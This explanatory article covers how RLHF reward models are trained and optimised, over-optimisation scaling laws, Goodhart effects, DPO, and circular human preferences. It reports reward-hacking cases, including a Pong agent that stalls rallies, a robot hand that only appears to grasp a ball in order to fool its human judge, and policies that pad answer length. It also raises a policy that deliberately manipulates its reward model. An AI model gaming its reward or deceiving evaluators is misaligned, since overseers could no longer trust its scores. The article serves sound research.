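# Scalar reward models in RLHF: reasoning, reward hacking and generalisation beyond the training data

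## How a reward model is trained on human comparisons and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score, and further training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic check, such as a maths problem with a known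 solution.

The standard reward model scores each answer with a single number, without writing out any reasoning. It makes mistakes, and training a language model against it tends to produce more of the answers it overrates. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the use of a single number, some the lack of reasoning, and some the training data. Others think any learned score becomes unreliable under enough optimisation. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact understanding of what the number represents and how training uses it.

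*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. After some first attempts on text in 2019, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models whose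 1.3-billion-parameter version people preferred to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

### Why people compare answers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that is higher when the behaviour is better. Chess has one built in. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, where somebody would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors. A simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what that person wanted.

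Text has the same problem. Summarisation researchers had a formula, ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, but Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters only about 57% of the time on summaries from their imitation-trained models. Agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, on summaries from the models they had trained with human feedback.

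Few of the people who can recognise a good backflip can perform one, which limits the use of human demonstrations for training. Having people grade every attempt as it happens would take too much of their time, because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model trained to stand in for the human grader greatly reduces that time. Christiano's team needed human feedback on less than 1% of their programs' interactions with the environment.

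People compare answers rather than mark them out of ten for practical reasons. Christiano's team found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. On the simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on scores, but on the Atari games neither was consistently better.

### From choices to a single number

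InstructGPT is a good running example. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by their labellers, a team of around 40 contractors. This produced the starting policy, the usual term for the language model under training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. The next three steps are to collect comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and optimise the policy.

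Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, minus any ties. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt in the same training batch.

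The reward model itself is a language model with a different last layer. As a language model reads a text, it builds up at each token (a word or piece of a word) a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Normally a final layer converts the hidden state at the last token into a probability for every possible next token. Developers remove that layer and attach a much smaller one, the scalar head, which takes a weighted sum:

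r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state once the model has read the prompt x and the answer y, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Stiennon's team started the head from random values. The rest of the network starts from the weights set in earlier training, which are then updated along with the head. Ouyang's team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

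The reward model reads the answer once and outputs a number, without writing any reasoning first. These two properties are separate, since a language model can write a page of criticism and then end with "7 out of 10". Evidence against scoring without written reasoning is therefore not, by itself, evidence against numerical scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

The labels are choices and the head outputs scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength p > 0, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)):

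P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82.

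The training loss follows from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a change of sign turns maximising into minimising. What remains, averaged over all comparisons, is

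loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. The slope of the loss determines how much each comparison changes the gap between the two scores. Its size is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.18 for A and 0.82 for B. Comparisons that the model already predicts with confidence hardly change the model. If labellers split 82 to 18 in favour of A, their opposing effects cancel out when the gap is about 1.5. The size of a gap therefore reflects how reliably people prefer one answer, not necessarily how much better they think it is.

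The curve is an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. It implies that the error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Christiano's team allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The model also can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and critics of the single number rely heavily on this limitation.

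### Only differences carry information

Adding 100 to both scores in the example does not change the loss, because the difference between 102.0 and 100.5 is still 1.5 and the predicted probability is still 0.82. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a training comparison belong to the same prompt. So r(x, y) + c(x) fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y) does, for any function c.

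The comparisons therefore don't determine whether an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 1 on another, or whether either is acceptable. Teams choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang's team shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon's team did the same with the reference summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set zero at the average score of the starting policy. Each of these methods shifts every score by the same constant, so the differences between prompts stay as the network happened to learn them.

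Doubling the scores widens a gap of 1.5 to 3.0 and raises the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95, so the data do constrain the scale of the scores.

### How well the score predicts people

The InstructGPT labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group who produced none of the data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating which group was left out. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. The small drop suggests that the models learned preferences that were not specific to the labellers they were trained on.

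A reward model thus predicts a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller does. Agreement between labellers is not a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy, however. Suppose that labellers are interchangeable and agree 72.6% of the time. A perfect predictor, one that always picked the majority's favourite, would then match an individual labeller between 72.6% and about 84% of the time. The figure would be 72.6% if labellers were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair of responses, and about 84% if the same share of them dissented on every pair. InstructGPT's reward models may therefore have had anywhere from zero to about eleven percentage points of accuracy left to gain.

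Accuracy improves slowly with more data and larger models. In the summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. All these figures come from answers much like the ones in the training data, and the next step moves the policy's answers away from that data.

### Optimising the policy

In the last step, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to give answers that scored well. This step needs no human judgements. Ouyang's team used 31,000 unlabelled prompts and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that treats the score as a reward for the complete answer.

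The policy does not chase the score alone. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the starting policy and E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes to them. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one puts its probability elsewhere. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

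The β of 0.02 used for InstructGPT is large enough to matter. If each token in a 200-token answer is 1.2 times as probable under the new policy as under the old, the logarithm of the ratio is 200 × log 1.2, or about 36, and the penalty is 0.73. This cancels a lead in score that would win about two comparisons in three.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason also applies to InstructGPT, where most of the comparisons came from policies trained only on demonstrations, so the reward model had to grade a policy whose output it had mostly not seen. Developers can collect new comparisons on the new policy and repeat the training, and both teams describe their procedure as a loop.

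Some theorists write the penalty as a constraint. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) maximises the policy's expected score subject to a KL divergence of at most K. In both versions, the arbitrary constant c(x) doesn't affect which policy is optimal, because it adds the same amount whatever the policy does on that prompt.

### Best-of-n

There is a simpler way to use a reward model, which involves no further training of the policy. Draw n answers to a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling. It costs n times as much computation per answer, but it is easy to run and researchers like it for experiments, partly because its KL divergence from the starting policy has a formula:

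KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from single-draw sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which can be derived from ranks. Each possible answer has a percentile u under the reward model, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The percentile of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density under best-of-n, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/n.

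With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. Even that much selection moves the policy surprisingly little by this measure, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. Language models repeat themselves, however, especially on short factual questions. If a policy always gives the same answer, best-of-n sampling doesn't change it, so the true divergence is zero for any n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound on the true divergence.

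### Proxy reward, gold reward and two kinds of failure

The proxy reward is the score that the policy or sampler maximises. The gold reward is the separate standard that the proxy is supposed to track, ideally what people would prefer on reflection. In the 2026 formulation, nobody ever observes the gold reward. Experimenters need one they can measure, so Stiennon's team sent the optimised summaries back to human labellers, while Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller ones on its choices. Such a model is easy to query, but it is also learned and has its own errors.

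Over-optimisation is the stage at which the average proxy reward keeps rising while the average gold reward falls. Stiennon's team saw this when they optimised hard against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for Pong only on comparisons from the start of training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rally repeated indefinitely.

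Reward hacking and over-optimisation can each occur without the other. The summarisation reward model favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and also shortened it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The policy trained with this model wrote longer summaries. Labellers still preferred its output to the human-written references about 65% of the time after a correction for length, so the gold reward had risen even though part of the policy's score came from length. That extra length may not all have been padding, since a longer summary also covers more. Conversely, many small errors in a reward model can together lower the gold reward without any identifiable trick by the policy. Reading the policy's answers may reveal a hack, but establishing over-optimisation requires measuring the gold reward.

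## How much optimisation a reward model can bear

Measuring the gold reward with human labellers is expensive. Answer quality changes only slightly between stages of optimisation, so each point on the curve takes many comparisons, and seeing the curve's shape takes many points. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the labellers with a large reward model. Other researchers have since reused the design many times, including on reasoning reward models.

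The gold standard was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The team generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts with the policy and used the gold model to label 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, after the team dropped two smaller ones that barely beat chance. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score of its answers during optimisation.

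### The two formulas

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao's team described the gold curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They took the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n they found

R = d(α − βd)

and for PPO

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores zero and measured in standard deviations of gold scores. The team fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises with distance, and β measures how fast that benefit declines. This β is unrelated to the β that weights the KL penalty in the training objective.

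The peak is where the slope of R reaches zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, and its height is α²/4β. The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. For PPO the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and its height is β times that distance.

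If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, round numbers chosen for illustration, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 or an n of about 1,400. The curve is very flat in n around this peak. With only 16 samples the formula gives 0.99, or 79% of the peak, and with 60,000 it still gives 1.16. The gold reward falls back to zero at about 200 billion samples. So best-of-n can over-optimise, but at practical values of n the larger problem may be the computation wasted on extra samples.

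The team found both formulas by trying several forms and keeping the ones that fitted, rather than deriving them from a theory, so it matters that one of them was tested on new data. They chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well. The PPO formula also extrapolated well from low to high KL, but its slope is infinite at the start, which is an obvious flaw. A version without this flaw extrapolated much worse. The proxy scores were harder to model than the gold scores, and the team found no satisfactory formula for them.

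These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao's team listed the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked at each n. At n = 10 it picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). At n = 100 it picked an answer about tornadoes (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). At n = 30,000 it picked a sentence describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and the gold score rose to 0.55, higher than for "A sponge".

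### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons and the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, the same α fit every proxy size, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. β appears in an exponent in the formula for the PPO peak, so small changes to it have a large effect. If α is 1, cutting β from 0.40 to 0.36 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 35 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.1.

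More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on held-out data to 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The team had expected larger models to start learning from less data, and other experiments inside OpenAI had suggested the same, so they acknowledged that the shared threshold might be an artefact of their setup.

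They also suspected that a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons determines how much optimisation it can withstand, regardless of the mix of model size and training data behind it, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, developers could estimate robustness without training a policy.

Gao's team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

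The KL penalty helped less in Gao's experiments than its usual justification suggests. Stiennon's team had included it partly to keep the policy near answers that the reward model could judge. In Gao's runs, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score at a given KL than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping. It made training settle closer to the starting policy, and stopping an unpenalised run at that distance would have given the same gold score. Gao's team set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO runs, though they warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

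KL is also a poor way to compare PPO with best-of-n. PPO needed far more KL to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a much higher KL. One reason is that best-of-n only selects among answers from the starting policy, so its KL grows with log n, while each PPO step builds on the last, so without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward. The KL values for best-of-n are also upper bounds. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

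### Collecting fresh comparisons

Gao's PPO formula also gives a forecast of the benefit of repeating the whole loop, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model in each round. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, that α and β stay the same in each round, and that the distances add up. Each round then earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together earn

d(α − β log d) + βd log k

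The first term is the gold reward from a single round, so fresh data adds βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 3.0, and in four rounds 4.3. The predicted reward rises without limit as k grows, which can't be right, and Gao's team expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

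Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, perhaps because it had more data. Reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, even though they had no more comparisons to learn from. So it matters which policy wrote the answers, as well as how many comparisons there are. Each round supplied comparisons on only 1,000 instructions, so Gao's threshold of 2,000 probably doesn't hold in general.

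This did not directly test βd log k. In the most robust version, Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to its starting point before every round, whereas Gao's calculation assumes that it continues from where it left off. When Wolf's team let the policy continue, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their rounds were also long, at 6,000 PPO steps each, while the calculation implies that shorter rounds work better. Developers who collect new data only after the gold score falls may be collecting it too late.

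### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four effects.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some error. Choosing the highest proxy scores also selects for lucky errors, so the results are worse than the scores suggest.
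- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the range where somebody checked it, and optimisation pushes beyond that range. An anemometer may read too low when the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. A teacher who alters the marks on a test has not taught anyone anything.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with different aims responds to the measure. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

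Gao's team argued that regressional error could not have produced their curves by itself. Let X be the gold reward of an answer and Z an independent error, so that the proxy score is X + Z, and let both follow normal distributions. Among answers with proxy score c, the average gold reward is

E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This is the regression line of X on X + Z. Its slope is their covariance, which is Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the errors vary as much as the gold rewards do, the slope is one half, and each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward, however high the proxy score already is. Larger errors make the line flatter but can't make it slope downwards. A developer whose reward model had only this kind of error would get smaller gains than the proxy score showed, but would have no reason to stop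 optimising.

Gold rewards did fall in the experiments, perhaps because the errors were not normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors with a heavy enough tail can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Gao's team thought the extremal effect was the main cause. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy keeps making answers longer well past the point where it helps. In other experiments with the same prompts, the team had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

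On this reading, the β term measures the extremal effect, and its decline in larger proxies means that they generalise better. The regressional effect appears in the α term, as the difference between the slope of the proxy score and the initial slope of the gold score. Causal errors would look much the same as regressional ones in these data. No experiment separated the effects, so this is an interpretation of the curves. It also needs care when applied to best-of-n, which selects only answers that the starting policy could have written. The proxies had trained on answers from that policy, so the answers that fooled them were presumably rare rather than wholly new in kind.

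Gao's team did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs. They warned that their formulas might not hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

### What an artificial gold standard leaves out

The sponge riddle shows the main limitation of the design. The gold model preferred the pothole, and the experiment defines its preference as correct. The experiment therefore cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. There may be many of these, because all the models came from the same family and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Gao's team also noted that human labels can differ from what people want. In experiments by Christiano's team, a robot hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to the human judge to be grasping a ball. A policy can exploit this kind of weakness in human judgement while both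 the proxy and gold scores rise, so Gao's curves probably understate the total problem.

Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies so that the proxies can't copy it exactly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complicated for any reward model to capture fully.

A model also labels comparisons more consistently than a group of people, which seems to make the resulting reward model harder to over-optimise. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on comparisons from three sources and evaluated each policy with the same kind of annotator that had labelled its training data. With human annotators, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation increased. With a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator, it did not fall, even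 though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%). The fall returned when the labels came from 13 different simulated annotators and a quarter of them were flipped at random. Dubois, Li and colleagues suggested that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails under less optimisation.

Inconsistent labels can't be the whole cause, because Gao's gold model was perfectly consistent and the gold score still fell. But the experiment suggests that using a consistent gold model overstates how much optimisation a reward model could withstand with human data. The human results from Dubois and colleagues also fit the flat top of the best-of-n curve. Annotators preferred the best of 16 answers to the answer from a reference model, OpenAI's Davinci003, 51% of the time, and the best of 1,024 answers 50.7% of the time.

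The basic shape does not depend on an artificial gold standard, since Stiennon and colleagues had already found it with paid labellers. But the numbers in Gao's formulas can't be taken as limits for a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It relies on a known solution to the KL-penalised objective. If λ is the price of KL, the best policy for a reward r is

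π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, leaving a loss that developers can apply directly to the policy. During training, the policy doesn't generate new answers or search for ones that a separate reward model overrates, so one might expect DPO to avoid over-optimisation.

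Policies can also over-optimise when they are trained without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven strengths of KL penalty for each, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL increased. When the penalty was weak, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

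Gao's PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Gao's best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than the PPO formula.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that this happens because the comparisons leave the policy badly under-determined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss depends only on how the policy treats the first two relative to each other, and it is lowest when the policy treats them equally. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them meets that condition, but so does a policy that, in the limit, puts all its probability on the third answer. In a small artificial decision problem with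 a single recorded comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

This means that over-optimisation can occur without a scalar head or a policy that searches against one. Scoring each answer with a single number could still be a cause, however, because the log ratio in DPO does this too. DPO also makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption about people's choices as a scalar reward model, and learns from the same limited supply of comparisons.

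### How the amount of data sets the limit

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no more information to work with.

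The argument uses a simplified model with a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The policy receives M comparisons, selected without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and then picks a suitable answer. The starting policy has no information about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The proof gives two separate upper bounds on the gain Δ above μ.

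The first ceiling comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality says that the average of any function f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Set f to t times the reward's excess over μ, for some positive number t. Under the starting policy the excess is just normal noise, so that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. It follows that tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

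Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). With a KL of 2, Δ is therefore at most two standard deviations, and reaching four requires a KL of at least 8. The initial square-root rise in Gao's curves has the same form.

The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the others, whose expected reward is still μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. The policy can't do better than pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of N normal variables exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N). The policy can also choose an answer outside the data, which makes the ceiling σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both ceilings apply whatever method turns the comparisons into a policy, and noise in the labels can't raise them. Aouad's team also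 constructed a dataset that comes within a factor of √2 of the combined ceiling when both budgets are large, so there is little room to tighten it.

The result suggests raising the KL budget, K, by as much as log M increases. A team that collects 500 times as many comparisons can therefore raise K by log 500, or about 6.2. For best-of-n, KL grows with log n, so the sensible number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

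To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They fitted straight lines to these results against different functions of M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. In a second set of tests, they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the same answers that approximates KL-penalised training. Across the ten settings they tried, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

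That is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55, about 40%. The measured gain need not rise by the same percentage, because the fitted lines don't have to pass through the origin.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy trained on noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) (with best-of-n, 95.4% against 95.1%). The two functions are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they are scaled to meet at both ends of that range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. With noiseless labels, √(log M) did fit significantly better for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies.

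There are other reasons for caution. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts, so adding comparisons on the same prompts might help less. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool without training a policy. The gold scores also departed from the normal distribution the proof assumes, although the formula still fitted.

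The choice between the two functions would matter more for much larger datasets. A second 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add as much gold reward as the first if log M is right, and about three-quarters as much if √(log M) is right.

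## First view: a single number cannot represent what people prefer

Each extra comparison improves the reward model less than the last, and critics of scalar rewards think some error would remain even with unlimited data. Giving each answer a single score assumes that people's preferences put the answers in one order, from worst to best. If they don't, no set of scores can represent those preferences correctly, and developers train the policy on whatever scores the reward model has learned.

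### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three raters each rank three answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of two to one correspond to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The scores would therefore have to satisfy

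r(A) − r(B) = log 2

r(B) − r(C) = log 2

r(C) − r(A) = log 2

The left-hand sides add to zero, since every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right-hand sides add to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no scores satisfy all three equations. Training still produces scores, and by symmetry all three are equal. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair has a clear majority.

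One person's preferences can also be circular. *ELSPR* (2025), a study of language models as judges, points to answers that each have a different strength. Suppose answer A ranks first for rigour, second for vividness and third for richness; B ranks second, third and first; and C ranks third, first and second. A judge who prefers the answer that ranks higher on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

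*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a general test for whether scoring each answer with a single number can exactly reproduce the log-odds for the pairs that raters compared. When the comparisons connect all the answers, such scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero along every route through compared pairs that returns to its starting answer.

Preferences can fail this test without being cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) also draws this distinction. In an example adapted from Xing's, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. There is no cycle, because A beats both B and C. But the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0 instead of zero.

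When the test fails and the log-odds are small, the Bradley-Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. If they compared every pair equally often, an answer's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of answers. That gives A a score of (0.4 + 0.4)/3, or 0.27, and B a score of (−0.4 + 2.0)/3, or 0.53. B scores higher than A in both this approximation and the exact fit, although most raters prefer A to B.

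The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collected. By the same approximation, A would come first if raters had held the same opinions but compared B with C less than a third as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

In Xing's version of the example, A is the best answer. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages take effort to notice, so raters with little time choose almost at random when comparing it with B or C. An even split can mean that two answers are about equally good or that the difference between them is hard to see, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality.

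### How common the circles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more raters, the probability of at least one majority circle approaches one as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that raters' rankings are random, drawn either uniformly or from a less uniform distribution. With three raters, three answers and equally likely rankings, the probability of a circle is 1 in 18. Real raters agree more than random ones, so these results don't estimate how often circles occur in practice.

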